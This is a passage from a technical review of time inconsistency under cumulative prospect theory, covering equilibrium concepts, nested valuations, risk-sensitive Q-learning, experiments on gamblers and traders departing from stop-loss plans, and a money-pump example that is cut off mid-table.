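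### Selves that last only an instant

Some equilibria in continuous time exist only because deviating for a single instant does not change the outcome. Immediate stopping is one example, and Nutz and Zhang point out that it is an equilibrium even when the payoff is certain to rise.

The alternative is to let each self control a short interval of length ε. *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008) defines equilibrium in this way for a consumer who discounts inconsistently. A policy is a weak equilibrium if the gain from deviating during the interval, divided by ε, has no positive limit as ε shrinks to zero. This still allows a positive gain that shrinks faster than the interval, such as ε². A strong equilibrium allows no gain once the interval is short enough. The difference disappears in discrete time, because each self then controls a step that does not shrink.

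In *Consistent Investment of Sophisticated Rank-Dependent Utility Agents in Continuous Time*, Hu, Jin and Zhou (2020) find a weak equilibrium for an investor who trades continuously until a fixed date T. Quiggin's rank-dependent utility weights cumulative probabilities as CPT does but has no reference point. The investor's utility function is concave, so the result covers probability weighting but not loss aversion or an S-shaped value function.

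In equilibrium, the investor behaves like an expected-utility maximizer in a market with a different reward for risk. If θ(t) is the market's actual reward for a unit of risk at time t, the investor acts as if it were λ(t)θ(t), where λ is a scaling factor rather than loss aversion. The factor is

λ(t) = √Λ(t) × h(√Λ(t)) / h′(√Λ(t)),

where Λ(t) is the sum of λ²θ² over the time remaining. The function h(x) is the average of w′(N(ξ)) exp(xξ), where ξ is a standard normal variable and N its distribution function. The investor's current factor therefore depends on the factors its later selves will use, and the calculation runs backwards from Λ(T) = 0. It can pass back a single number instead of a distribution because final wealth in this equilibrium depends on a normally distributed variable, whose remaining variance is Λ(t).

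One example uses w(p) = N(N⁻¹(p)/√2), which has an inverted S shape and raises a probability of 0.05 to about 0.12. Then h(x) = exp(x²), and λ is always 1/2. With exponential utility, the investor holds half as much in risky assets as without probability weighting. An expected-utility maximizer with twice the risk aversion would hold the same portfolio, so an observer could not distinguish the two by their trades. Unlike the agent in the never-starting theorem, this investor can choose how much to hold at each moment.

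The existence proof needs a condition on the weighting function near the deadline, which requires h′(0) = 0 if the function is constant over time. This holds in the example, where w treats good and bad extremes symmetrically. It fails for Tversky and Kahneman's function with a fixed parameter of 0.61, which gives a probability of 1/2 a weight of 0.421. Hu, Jin and Zhou verify their conditions for a version of that function that changes over time. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, an equilibrium might still exist for the fixed version.

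### Computing equilibria by iteration

Cao and Wang also study a way to compute equilibria for infinite-horizon processes. They add a bonus for randomizing, weighted by τ, to each self's payoff. Each self then has a unique best reply, a randomized policy that changes smoothly with the policies of later selves. Each round of their policy iteration evaluates the current policy for every self, then replaces it with their best replies.

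If later rewards count for little enough, the iteration converges exponentially to the unique equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. In the original problem, the most that any self could gain by deviating after n rounds, adjusted for the size of its state, is at most a constant times

τ(1 + |ln τ|) + (κ/τ)ⁿ⁻¹ × (distance of the first guess from the equilibrium),

where κ depends on the process and its discounting. A smaller bonus reduces the first term but slows convergence, and the guarantee fails when τ is no larger than κ. Cao and Wang give an example with two states and weak discounting in which the iteration alternates between two policies, even though the problem with the bonus has only one equilibrium.

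Because payoffs are expected sums, their method needs only one number for each pair of evaluating self and future state. With nonlinear probability weighting, it would have to track a distribution for each augmented state, and their convergence proof would not apply. The theorems of Huang and colleagues and of Hu, Jin and Zhou allow probability weighting, but they cover only one-dimensional stopping and a particular investment problem, not a general decision process with no final date.

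Learning an equilibrium in an unknown environment is even harder. *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems* (2026) describes progress on this problem in continuous time as very limited, despite rapid advances in reinforcement learning for time-consistent objectives.

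## Applying prospect theory separately at each step

An agent can avoid changing its plans if it gives up the whole-return objective and applies the CPT valuation one step at a time. The nested valuation of a state x is

V(x) = maxₐ C[r(x, a) + βV(x′)],

where r(x, a) is the immediate reward, β the discount factor, x′ the random next state, and C the CPT value of the quantity in brackets. With a last date, the agent computes V backwards from the end. Without one, it needs a function V that satisfies the equation in every state.

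Lin's *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2013) brought CPT into stochastic control with a nested measure of this kind. For problems with no final date, *Probabilistically distorted risk-sensitive infinite-horizon dynamic programming* (2018), by Lin, Jie and Marcus, offers a CPT-inspired criterion as an alternative to expected utility and to coherent risk measures, a standard family in finance. Coherent measures must be convex, which means roughly that they never penalize diversification. CPT is not convex, because under CPT people seek risk in some situations and avoid it in others.

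Dynamic programming requires monotonicity, meaning that raising an outcome never lowers the value of a prospect, but it does not require convexity. CPT is monotone, so if the agent switches to a continuation that it values more highly in some later state, its value at every earlier date rises or stays the same. The best continuation from each state is then part of a best plan from the start, and the agent has no reason to abandon that plan. *Optimal Control with Distorted Probability Distributions* uses step-by-step versions of probability weighting in the same way for finite-horizon problems with bounded costs, and proves that an optimal policy exists.

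### When the equation has one solution

Without a last date, monotonicity alone does not guarantee a unique solution. Suppose rewards are bounded, the slope of v never exceeds L, and w⁺(p) + w⁻(1 − p) never exceeds 1. Raising every next-state value by d then raises the current value by at most βLd. If βL is below 1, each backward step shrinks the differences between candidate solutions, so exactly one bounded solution exists and repeating the step converges to it.

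With a linear v and no loss aversion, L is 1 and any discounting satisfies the condition. With a loss aversion of 2.25, β must be below 0.44. If β is 0.9 and the agent loses 1 for certain at every step, an agent that maximizes expected discounted return values the infinite stream at −10. The nested agent multiplies a later loss by 2.25 again at each earlier step, so it values one, two and three steps of losses at −2.25, −6.8 and −16.0, and the value falls without limit as the horizon grows. Tversky and Kahneman's power function never satisfies the condition because it is infinitely steep at the reference point.

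The repeated multiplication occurs because the agent passes back a CPT value as if it were an amount of money. Even a sure $100 shrinks to 58 after one application of v and 35 after two. The agent can instead pass back the certainty equivalent of each prospect, which leaves sure amounts unchanged and isolates the effect of probability weighting.

### What happens to long shots

Suppose a player receives a prize only after winning several even-money tosses in a row. The whole-return objective applies w once to the probability of winning every toss, while the nested valuation applies w to each toss's probability and multiplies the results. The table also includes a second kind of long shot, a prize that the player can win on any one of many draws. The weighting parameter is 0.65.

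| Event | True probability | Whole-return weight | Nested weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five wins in a row | 0.031 | 0.093 | 0.016 |
| Ten wins in a row | 0.00098 | 0.011 | 0.00026 |
| A 1% chance at each of 10 draws | 0.096 | 0.174 | 0.382 |
| A 0.1% chance at each of 100 draws | 0.095 | 0.174 | 0.670 |

The whole-return agent gives five wins in a row a weight three times their probability, while the nested agent gives them roughly half their probability. The nested agent weights each win at 0.439 instead of 0.5, and this shortfall compounds with each toss. For ten wins in a row, the two agents' weights differ by a factor of about 40.

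The problem is reversed when a small chance recurs. The nested agent gives each 1% chance a weight of 0.047, and this overweighting accumulates over the draws, so it exaggerates the chance of winning at some point even more than the whole-return agent does. The same holds for a small risk of disaster that recurs at every step.

The weight also depends on how finely the modeller divides time. A 5% chance of a prize has a weight of 0.122 if it resolves in one draw. If it resolves in several stages with equal probabilities of success, the nested weight is 0.076 for two stages, 0.022 for five and 0.005 for ten, although the prize and its overall probability are the same. With Tversky and Kahneman's function, the weight tends to zero as the number of stages grows, because w is infinitely steep near certainty. By Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, a consistent CPT agent cannot avoid this failure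 of law invariance.

### The casino, one bet at a time

Barberis's five-round casino shows how nested valuation can reverse an agent's attitude to risk. Suppose an agent has the preferences in his main example and keeps its wealth on entry as its reference point, but applies probability weighting to each $10 bet separately and passes each bet's certainty equivalent back to the previous round.

This agent enters because it values the casino at 1.2. It plans to leave as soon as it is ahead and to keep betting while it is behind, and it does so. It has a 20/32 chance of winning $10, a 4/32 chance of breaking even, and a 5/32 chance of losing $30 or more. Under the whole-return objective, this distribution has a value of −8.7, as bad as a sure loss of about $6.40. This value is worse than the −6.3 that the naive agent gets by abandoning its plan.

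A run of five losses has probability 1/32, and the whole-return agent gives it a weight of 0.131. The nested agent applies a weight of 0.354 to each loss, so the whole run gets a weight of only about 0.006. It therefore gives little weight to the danger of chasing losses, and the same compounding removes the appeal of a run of wins. The whole-return agent prefers something like a lottery ticket, whereas the nested agent, with the same parameters, accepts a likely small gain and an unlikely large loss. The nested agent also doesn't change its mind later and abandon that plan.

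### When the nested value can stand in for the whole

The two valuations agree exactly if the agent faces only one chance move. They also agree if weighting is linear, the state includes the running total, and the agent applies v only to the final total. In longer problems with curved weighting, whether the nested value is a reasonable substitute depends on the size of the probabilities at each step.

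With a weighting parameter of 0.65, w raises probabilities below about 0.36 and lowers those above it. The nested agent therefore still overweights a chain of events that are each unlikely. If an accident requires three safety devices to fail one after another, each with a probability of 10%, its probability is 0.001, its whole-return weight is 0.011 and its nested weight is 0.006. The nested agent is less worried about the accident than the whole-return agent, but more worried than the probability justifies. In contrast, the nested agent underweights a rare outcome made up of ordinary steps, such as even-money bets or daily price changes.

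Power weighting functions, w(p) = p^δ, avoid the problem with chains. They satisfy w(pq) = w(p)w(q), so weighting a run of wins once gives the same result as weighting it toss by toss. But with δ below 1, they overweight every probability, not only small ones, and they do not fix the treatment of recurring chances.

The nested valuation can also be the right objective if people judge each step separately. A modeller who adopts it for that reason has to define what counts as a step. Replacing daily steps with hourly ones while keeping the same probability weighting function w changes the agent's preferences as well as the precision of the calculation.

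### Learning from surprises

A learner that does not know the transition probabilities must estimate the CPT value from experience. In *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021), the learner takes the same action from the same state many times, each time adding the immediate cost to the discounted stored value of what comes next. It then sorts the totals, gives each one the decision weight for its rank, and moves its stored value towards the result. It needs repeated samples because a single sample has a weight of 1 whatever w is, so updating from one sample at a time would remove probability weighting. The learner can return to the same state many times in a simulator, but often not in a real environment.

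Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, need only one sample per update because they do without an explicit weighting function. They start from Q-learning, a standard method that stores a value Q(x, a) for each state and action. After each step, the learner computes the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the stored value. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the stored value in proportion to this error. Shen and colleagues first pass the error through a utility function u:

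Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η u(r + β max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)), where the maximum runs over b

and η is the learning rate. If u(0) = 0, the learner values a random outcome X at the number m for which the average of u(X − m) is zero. The stored value thus serves as the reference point, and a gain is an outcome better than the learner expected.

This valuation is monotone, and adding a sure amount to every outcome raises it by exactly that amount. Given these properties, discounting alone ensures that the Bellman equation has a unique solution, even with loss aversion. Shen and colleagues prove that the learner converges to this solution with probability 1 if the slope of u lies between two positive bounds, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates fall at a suitable pace. Power functions do not satisfy the slope condition, so Shen and colleagues truncate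 them at large errors and approximate them near zero. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes* (Shen, Stannat and Obermayer, 2011) provides the theory behind their Bellman equation and covers a general class of risk-sensitive valuations with either discounted or average criteria.

The utility function also distorts probabilities. Suppose u(x) is k₊x^l for positive errors and −k₋(−x)^l for negative ones, and that an outcome is either good, with probability p, or bad. Solving for m gives the good outcome an implied weight of

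A / (1 + A), where A = [k₊p / (k₋(1 − p))]^(1/l).

Two of the functions that Shen and colleagues plot then produce these weights:

| Probability of the good outcome | Convex for gains, concave for losses (l = 2, k₊ = 0.5, k₋ = 1) | Concave for gains, convex for losses (l = 0.5, k₊ = 1, k₋ = 1.5) | Tversky and Kahneman, gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.132 |
| 0.50 | 0.414 | 0.308 | 0.421 |
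| 0.95 | 0.755 | 0.994 | 0.793 |

The first function gives weights close to Tversky and Kahneman's, but its curvature is the opposite of their value function's. The second has the same curvature as their value function but gives almost no weight to small chances of a good outcome. This framework uses one curve in place of both v and w, and that curve cannot have the usual shape of both. Shen and colleagues match the second pattern to prospect theory's weighting of losses, but this is hard to reconcile with the 1992 estimates, in which people also overweight small probabilities of losses.

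Shen and colleagues also fitted the method to the choices of 30 people who played an investment game. Each round consisted of three decisions to invest between 0 and 3 euros, and the amounts invested determined which stock came next. Cautious choices led on average to a loss. Over 80 rounds, the method described the choices far better than ordinary Q-learning, with a 500-point improvement on a score that penalizes extra parameters. A version that applied u to the rewards alone improved the score by 23 points. For most participants, the best-fitting u was concave for positive errors and convex for negative ones, a shape that underweights unlikely outcomes. The fit supports the method's treatment of surprises, but it does not show that people value each step separately, because the study did not test a model that values the whole round at once.

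### Several solutions to one problem

Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, also leave out probability weighting, but they apply an S-shaped function u to the value of the future instead of to the error. Apart from small noise and occasional random actions, their learner looks for values that satisfy

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + β Σ q(x′ | x, a) u(max Q(x′, b)), where the sum runs over x′ and the maximum over b.

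The equation has one solution if the slope of u is below 1/β everywhere, but it may have several if u is steeper in the middle. In that case, Borkar and Chandak prove that there is a largest and a smallest solution, and that every other solution lies between them in every component. They also show that the differential equation the learner tracks settles at one of these solutions from almost any starting point.

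The solutions can be far apart. In an example based on one of their simulations, the reward is always 2, β is 0.8, and u jumps from nearly 0 to nearly 10 over a narrow range. If the stored values are low, the future adds almost nothing and the learner's value stays at about 2. If they are high, it stays at about 2 + 0.8 × 10, or 10, which is also the ordinary discounted value. Two learners with the same preferences and experience can therefore end up with values that differ by a factor of five because their initial estimates were different.

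Borkar and Chandak ran simulations with between 2 and 100 states and actions. In randomly generated problems, the learner always ended at the largest or the smallest solution. They found four stable solutions only in a case they built by hand, with four states and two actions. Applying u to the reward and the future value together gave similar results, with more extreme solutions. They set aside the version that transforms the error because its new stored value is not a weighted average of the old value and the new estimate.

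Other learners apply prospect theory only when choosing a strategy. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026), an agent in a repeated game uses Q-learning to estimate the payoffs of different strategies, then picks the one with the highest CPT value. These are ordinary Q-learning estimates, so the weighting does not compound from step to step.

An S-shaped value function can appear without any prospect theory in the objective. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies agents that maximize ordinary expected return but may fall into a catastrophic state that ends the process. Their optimal values are S-shaped and show loss aversion, and a Q-learner that did not know the transition probabilities reproduced the pattern. Such an agent obeys the ordinary Bellman equation and keeps to its plans, so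 loss aversion in an agent's values is not evidence of time inconsistency.

### Weights that change over time

Ma, Wong and Zhang (2021), in *Time-Consistent Conditional Expectation under Probability Distortion*, keep the whole-return value at the start and adjust the later weights to agree with it. Suppose a payoff rises with the number of heads in two tosses. With a weighting parameter of 0.65, heads on the first toss has a weight of w(1/2), or 0.439. After heads, another head has a weight of w(1/4)/w(1/2), or 0.668. After tails, a head has a weight of

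[w(3/4) − w(1/2)] / [1 − w(1/2)] = 0.286.

Multiplying the weights along the paths now gives two heads a weight of 0.293, equal to the whole-return weight w(1/4). In the earlier choice between a sure 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000, the same kind of ratio gives the win a weight of w(0.20)/w(0.25), or 0.886, at the node. The gamble is then worth about 3,545, more than the sure 3,000, so the agent gambles as it planned.

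The method has two drawbacks. First, an agent's weights depend on where it started, so two agents in the same position with the same weighting function w can weight the same toss differently. Second, the payoff must always rise with the underlying process, because the ranking of outcomes must be known in advance. The method values a payoff from a given process, but in a decision problem the agent's actions change the probabilities and sometimes the ranking, so the weights at a node depend on the plan the agent is still trying to find.

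An investor usually fixes an objective for the final date and solves backwards. He, Strub and Zariphopoulou (2021), in *Forward Rank-Dependent Performance Criteria*, study forward criteria, under which the investor starts with today's objective and lets later ones develop so that the strategy that is best today remains best. They prove that an investor with rank-dependent utility either never buys risky assets or has a weighting function whose slope is a normalized power of the quantile function of the state price, which Jin and Zhou's investor also faces.

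In the second case, the market largely determines the weighting function, which leaves little room for the investor's psychology. A quantile function never falls, so any power of it is monotonic. The weighting function must therefore be convex or concave throughout, which rules out the inverted S shape that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. An investor who overweights both very good and very bad outcomes cannot have a forward criterion of this kind and still invest.

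### Preferences with memory

A recursion can also allow preferences to depend on the past. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, identifies the smallest memory that supports a recursive valuation in finite-horizon problems where preferences may depend on all past states and consumption. Two histories count as the same in this memory if they end in the same physical state, the agent is indifferent between them under every common continuation plan, and they remain equivalent after every common next step. If the agent's feasible consumption also depends only on this memory and the physical state, a Bellman recursion finds the best policy under some regularity conditions.

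This covers habits, wealth effects and reference points that follow past consumption by a known rule. It does not recover the whole-return objective, because Haskell assumes dynamic consistency: if one continuation is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it must be at least as good today. The whole-return agent's reversal between a sure 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000 violates this axiom. Remembering more past events would not help, because the reversal depends on the chance of missing the node, and an agent that has reached the node has no record of missing it in its history.

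## Laboratory and field evidence that people depart from their plans

Researchers have tested whether people change their plans by asking for those plans in advance and comparing them with later choices. In most of these studies, people took more risk after losses than they had planned and less after gains, as a naive agent does in Barberis's casino model. The evidence is less consistent about what people initially plan and why they change their minds.

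### Choosing before or after chance moves

The earlier choice between a sure 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000 illustrates the common ratio effect. Many people take the sure amount in that choice but prefer the chance of 4,000 when both probabilities are a quarter as large. This does not show that anyone changes a plan, because each choice can be between one-stage lotteries.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used real money to find out where the preference turns around. They tested four principles that together would make the two choices agree:

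- Timing independence: people choose the same option at the node as they would have chosen for it in advance.
- Separability: risks that are already over do not affect the choice at the node.
- Reduction: people treat a two-stage lottery like a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.
- Frame independence: the way a problem is described does not affect the choice.

Only timing independence failed, which is the property that naive and sophisticated agents give up. A resolute agent would have violated separability, and an agent with a nested valuation would have violated reduction. Heimer and colleagues point out that participants had not realized any gains or losses when they chose, so they could not have been chasing losses.

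In *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence*, Hey and Paradiso also reject timing independence, using three decision problems that differed only in when the uncertainty resolved. However, *When Allais meets Ulysses* compares the same person's choices across different problems and also finds violations of reduction, which depend strongly on the size of the probabilities. Some people may therefore judge the stages of a lottery separately, at least for some probabilities.

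### Two rounds of betting

In other experiments, people won or lost before choosing again. Barkan and Busemeyer (1999), in *Changing plans*, linked time inconsistency to the effect of experience on the reference point. In *Modeling Dynamic Inconsistency with a Changing Reference Point* (2003), they required participants to play one gamble. Participants said beforehand whether they planned to take a second, then made a final choice after learning the result of the first.

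Barkan, Danziger and colleagues, in *Framing reference points* (2005), describe how people typically depart from their plans. After a gain they had anticipated, people reject a second gamble they had planned to accept, and after a loss they accept one they had planned to reject. A common explanation is that people ignore the first outcome when they plan but include it when they choose. This easily explains the change after a loss, when a fair bet offers a chance to get back to zero.

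It explains the change after a gain only if loss aversion is weak. Suppose probability weighting is linear, the value function has an exponent of 0.88, and the person faces an even-odds bet whose possible loss equals the amount just won. Someone who would accept this bet with no prior gain or loss rejects it after the gain only if the loss aversion coefficient λ is below about 1.17. With stronger loss aversion, any bet good enough to accept without the gain is still acceptable after it, because the gain cushions the possible loss.

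According to Heimer and colleagues, two later experiments, by Andrade and Iyer (2009) and by Ploner (2017), also had two rounds. In both, as in Barkan and Busemeyer's 2003 experiment, people took more risk after a loss than after a gain. But participants in the two later experiments had planned to bet more after a gain, whereas Barkan and Busemeyer's had planned to bet more after a loss.

Cumulative prospect theory at the median estimates predicts the plans found by Andrade and Iyer and by Ploner. In the earlier example of a compulsory toss for 100 and an optional second one, a plan to continue only after a win is worth −28, and a plan to continue only after a loss is worth −46. An agent with linear weighting would prefer the plan to continue only after a loss, but would also keep to it. Barkan and Busemeyer's results are therefore harder to explain, because their participants planned to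 bet more after a loss and still changed their plans.

The first bet was compulsory in Ploner's experiment and in Barkan and Busemeyer's, so their results cannot show what kind of plan leads people to start gambling. Andrade and Iyer's participants could revise their plans freely, so they had little reason to state those plans carefully. These experiments also had only two rounds, which gave participants few ways to change the distribution of their winnings.

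### Traders who had to state their limits

In a study published in the *American Economic Review* in January 2025, Heimer and colleagues addressed these gaps by combining trading records with a series of experiments. Their 2023 working paper gives the detailed figures. The records cover 187,521 customers of an online brokerage between June 2013 and August 2015. Most of them traded contracts on exchange rates, usually with borrowed money. The brokerage required every new position to have a gain limit and a loss limit, and closed the position automatically if it reached either one. Until then, traders could move either limit or close the position themselves.

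Some 46% of traders most often used a loss-exit plan, in which the loss limit is closer to the opening price than the gain limit. Another 32% most often used a gain-exit plan, and 22% most often used the brokerage's default of equally distant limits. The difference between loss-exit and gain-exit plans is smaller when positions are counted instead of traders. Of about 15.6 million positions, 39% began with a loss-exit plan and 34% with a gain-exit plan, so loss-exit plans made up only 53% of the positions with unequal limits.

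Traders' later behaviour was much more one-sided. They most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning one by closing it by hand before it reached the gain limit. The same was true of positions that started with a loss-exit plan. Allowing for borrowing, the median position opened with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points further away than the loss limit, but by the time it closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

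Heimer and colleagues simulated the returns that the original limits would have produced and found a skewness of +0.3, whereas the actual returns had a skewness of −3.29. Fewer than 40% of positions closed at a loss, but the losses were much larger than the gains. The change of sign is more informative than the size of the difference, because a few extreme losses can greatly affect skewness. The simulation also left out positions with equal limits and drew each price change independently from past returns.

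The stated limits may not have been full plans. A trader who always meant to sell by hand might have entered a distant gain limit because the brokerage required one. New information could also have justified revising a plan, although the median position lasted only 3.6 hours, which left little time for news. Overconfidence is another possible explanation, since these traders lose money on average and may not know it. More experienced traders made similar plans, but Heimer and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out overconfidence without data on beliefs.

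### Twenty-six fair bets

The experiments, with 2,621 participants in total, avoid most of these problems because participants knew the odds. In the main experiment, 295 people could stake 50 cents on a fair bet that either doubled or lost the stake. One group was offered a single bet. A second group received $13 and could make up to 26 bets, stopping at any time. A third group faced the same 26 bets but, before deciding whether to start, set a gain limit and a loss limit, which the experimenters enforced.

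Two further versions used 10-cent bets. One added a group with non-binding limits. The other removed the initial endowment and offered a choice between a sure amount and a gamble. The table gives the share of each group that accepted the first bet:

| Treatment | 50-cent bets (295 people) | 10-cent bets (940 people) | 10-cent bets, no endowment (583 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet | 60.8% | 67.7% | 38.5% |
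| Up to 26 bets, no limits | 81.8% | 85.0% | 67.2% |
| Up to 26 bets, binding limits | 94.9% | 93.5% | 79.1% |
| Up to 26 bets, non-binding limits | – | 92.6% | – |

In all three versions, people were more willing to accept a bet when more bets could follow, and still more willing when they could set binding limits. In the main experiment, 85% of the plans were loss-exit and 7% were gain-exit. The average gain limit was $7.88 and the average loss limit was $4.06.

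People betting without limits did the opposite. The cleanest comparison is immediately after the first bet, when chance alone has determined who won and who lost. Winners were 18.9 percentage points less likely than losers to continue, whereas under the plans of the group with binding limits they would have been 3.2 points more likely. The 3.2-point difference is not statistically significant by itself, but the 22.1-point gap between plans and behaviour is. One round later, winners were 26.9 points less likely than losers to be still betting, but the plans implied that they would be 12.2 points more likely. Both of these differences are significant.

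The final results show the same reversal. The plans implied a loss for 48.6% of participants and a gain for 39.5%, but among those who played without limits, 35.8% lost and 48.1% won. Their results were negatively skewed, but the skew was only marginally significant (p = 0.066).

These comparisons involve different people, so they do not show any one person breaking a plan. People unwilling to start without binding limits might also have planned differently from the rest. To allow for this, Heimer and colleagues removed randomly chosen loss-exit planners from the group with limits until both groups had the same number of players. The planned and actual results still differed significantly.

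The treatment with non-binding limits compares the same people's plans and choices. All 149 participants stated their limits when there was an even chance that the limits would bind, so they had a reason to state them truthfully. Among those who later reached a limit, 80.7% kept betting. Most of the limits they reached were loss limits, and in 56% of those cases they continued to the last round. However, they could stop only on reaching a limit, so this treatment cannot show whether people stop too early after gains. Their results were less positively skewed than planned, with a skewness of 0.28 instead of 0.47, but not negatively skewed.

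### What could explain the reversal

Heimer and colleagues simulated several theories for the 26-round game:

| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | The agent has no reason to break a plan |
| Probability weighting without a reference point | The agent starts with a loss-exit plan but usually then plays to the end, whether it is winning or losing |
| Strong preference for immediate rewards | The agent refuses to start |
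| Unforeseen reset of the reference point after every bet | The agent stops early, equally after gains and losses |
| CPT with a fixed reference point | The agent starts with a loss-exit plan, then stops early after gains and continues after losses |

Only the last prediction matches the observed reversal. The comparison rules out a full reset after every bet, but not a partial one. An unforeseen partial reset can also make an agent stop after a gain and continue after a loss, as in the earlier example of a favourable bet. But without probability weighting, such a reset does not explain why people choose a loss-exit plan for fair bets. The plans are therefore better evidence for probability weighting than the later choices.

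Heimer and colleagues did not include salience theory, under which people can also prefer positively skewed bets and change their plans. Dertwinkel-Kalt and Frey used this theory to explain their stopping experiment, in which participants also took more risk after losses than their revisable plans implied. Evidence for loss-exit plans therefore supports a taste for positive skewness, which both the CPT weighting function and other theories can explain.

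A separate experiment tested this taste without any sequence of choices. In it, 148 people could keep $3 or take one of two lotteries. The first paid $6 with probability 0.4 and otherwise $1. The second paid $5 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. The lotteries have the same mean and variance, but the first is positively skewed and the second negatively skewed. About 76% of people took a lottery, and 77% of those chose the positively skewed one.

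At the median estimates, with $3 as the reference point, the first lottery is worth −1.17 and the second −1.45. With linear weighting, the values are −1.43 and −1.26 and the ranking reverses, so the preference for the first lottery fits probability weighting. But an expected-utility maximizer with a square-root utility function also prefers the first lottery, with an expected utility of 1.58 versus 1.34, because the second may pay nothing. Under both theories, a sure $3 is worth more than either lottery, so neither explains why most people took a risk.

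Participants may have gambled partly because they were not risking their own money. In another experiment, 59 people saw the same one-round bet described in two ways. 55.9% accepted it when they had been given 10 cents to stake, but only 23.7% did when it was described as a choice between 10 cents for sure and an even chance of 20 cents. Differences between treatments are therefore better evidence for a theory than the overall willingness to gamble.

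Participants also planned to take larger losses than the theory predicts. In Heimer and colleagues' simulations, every CPT agent with a loss-exit plan chose the smallest possible loss limit and a gain limit too high to matter. The average participant's limits were close to eight net losses and sixteen net wins. A player has only about a 12% chance of reaching either limit before the last round. At the median estimates, with a weighting parameter of 0.65, this plan is as bad as a sure loss of about 46 cents, while a plan to stop at the first net loss, with no gain limit, is as bad as a sure loss of only about 4 cents. Individual plans may differ widely from the average, but the theory predicts the direction of these plans much better than their size.

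### Mistakes about the odds and mistakes about oneself

A false belief that a stopping plan can make a fair bet profitable on average does not explain why so many people started betting in Heimer and colleagues' experiment. They told one group that their average result would be zero whatever limits they set, and 95.7% of that group started betting, compared with 95.4% of a group that did not receive the message.

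However, the message did not address every possible mistake. Players who have just lost may continue because they think a win is due. This belief would produce the same pattern as a CPT agent's attempt to get back to zero. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking players, just before they choose, how likely they are to win the next bet.

Heimer and colleagues also asked whether the plan or the later choice better reflects what people want. They told 160 people the result of their first bet, then asked at what total gain and what total loss they would stop. Whether they had won or lost, people set gain limits that were, on average, more than twice as high as their loss limits. Heimer and colleagues conclude that the original plan reflects people's preferences and that chasing losses is a mistake.

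A naive agent might well give the same answer without misjudging the odds, because it can chase losses while always planning to stop after one more loss. The experiment therefore shows that people still want loss-exit plans after a loss, but it cannot show that their earlier preference was the true one.

### How many people foresee the change

A sophisticated agent should be more willing to start if it can bind itself. In the main experiment, binding limits raised the share of people who started by 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 22). The increase was 8.5 points in the larger experiment with 10-cent bets and about 12 points in the version without an endowment.

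These figures suggest that few people are fully sophisticated in the CPT model's sense. In Heimer and colleagues' simulations, an agent that has a loss-exit plan but cannot bind itself to it always stays out if it foresees breaking the plan. About 80% of the group with binding limits started with a loss-exit plan. If all of them had been fully sophisticated CPT agents, removing the limits would have cut participation by about 80 percentage points. The actual drop was 13 points, so under this model at most about one in six loss-exit planners was fully sophisticated.

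The other five in six need not be naive. Some may know they might go too far but enjoy gambling enough to start anyway. Others may underestimate how far they will depart from their plans, or intend to keep to them through willpower alone. Since each person took part in only one treatment, the data do not show which people would have decided differently if they could have bound themselves to a plan.

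The results for non-binding limits make even the share of sophisticated people uncertain. These limits raised participation from 85.0% to 92.6%, almost as much as binding limits did, although most people who reached them kept betting. A fully sophisticated agent would have known such limits would not stop it. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", in which people know they need help keeping to a plan but overestimate how well a non-binding limit will work.

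Alternatively, being asked for limits may make gambling more attractive, whether or not the limits bind. Setting limits may draw attention to the large gains that a plan makes possible, or make the game seem safer. Both groups with limits had to make a plan, while the group without limits did not. Heimer and colleagues tested whether people started because they had already put effort into planning. Participation was just as high, at 95.6%, when people set binding limits only after the first bet. This rules out prior planning effort as the reason they started, but they knew beforehand that they would set limits, so the prospect of limits could still have attracted them.

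A more direct test would let people choose between playing with and without binding limits, or make them pay for the limits. For some parameter values, the simulated CPT agent would pay up to 1.66 times the stake, or 83 cents in the main experiment. Paying would show that a person values the restriction but not why, because someone who fears acting on impulse or misjudging the odds might pay for the same protection.

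The difference between binding and non-binding limits also matters outside the laboratory. European rules require portfolio managers and advisers to notify clients whose portfolios have fallen by 10% since the start of the quarter. Heimer and colleagues compare this requirement to a non-binding loss limit and warn that it may encourage people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. But they did not test the requirement, and their experiment with non-binding limits used 10-cent bets.

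## How a trader can profit from an agent that changes its plans

An agent that prefers one option now and another later may pay for a swap today and pay again tomorrow to reverse it. If the agent accepts every trade willingly but ends up worse off in every outcome, the trader has run a money pump. A trader can build one from the earlier choice between a sure 3,000 and a 0.8 chance of 4,000, which the agent reaches with probability 1/4.

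### Two swaps at 50 each

Suppose the agent starts with a right to the sure 3,000 if it reaches the node. Its value function is linear except that losses count 2.25 times, its weighting parameter is 0.65, and its reference point stays at its initial wealth. Before chance has moved, a trader offers to replace the sure 3,000 with the gamble for a payment of 50. The agent would then be 3,950 ahead with probability 0.20 and 50 behind otherwise, which is worth

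3,950 × w(0.20) − 2.25 × 50 × w(0.80) = 1,027 − 72 = 955.

The original right is worth 880, so the agent pays. If it reaches the node, the gamble is worth

3,950 × w(0.80) − 2.25 × 50 × w(0.20) = 2,528 − 29 = 2,499.

The trader now offers to return the sure 3,000 for another 50. Accepting leaves the agent 2,900 ahead, so a naive agent pays again.

| | No trade | After the first swap | After both swaps |
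|---|---|---|---|
| Agent misses the node | 0 | −50 | −50 |
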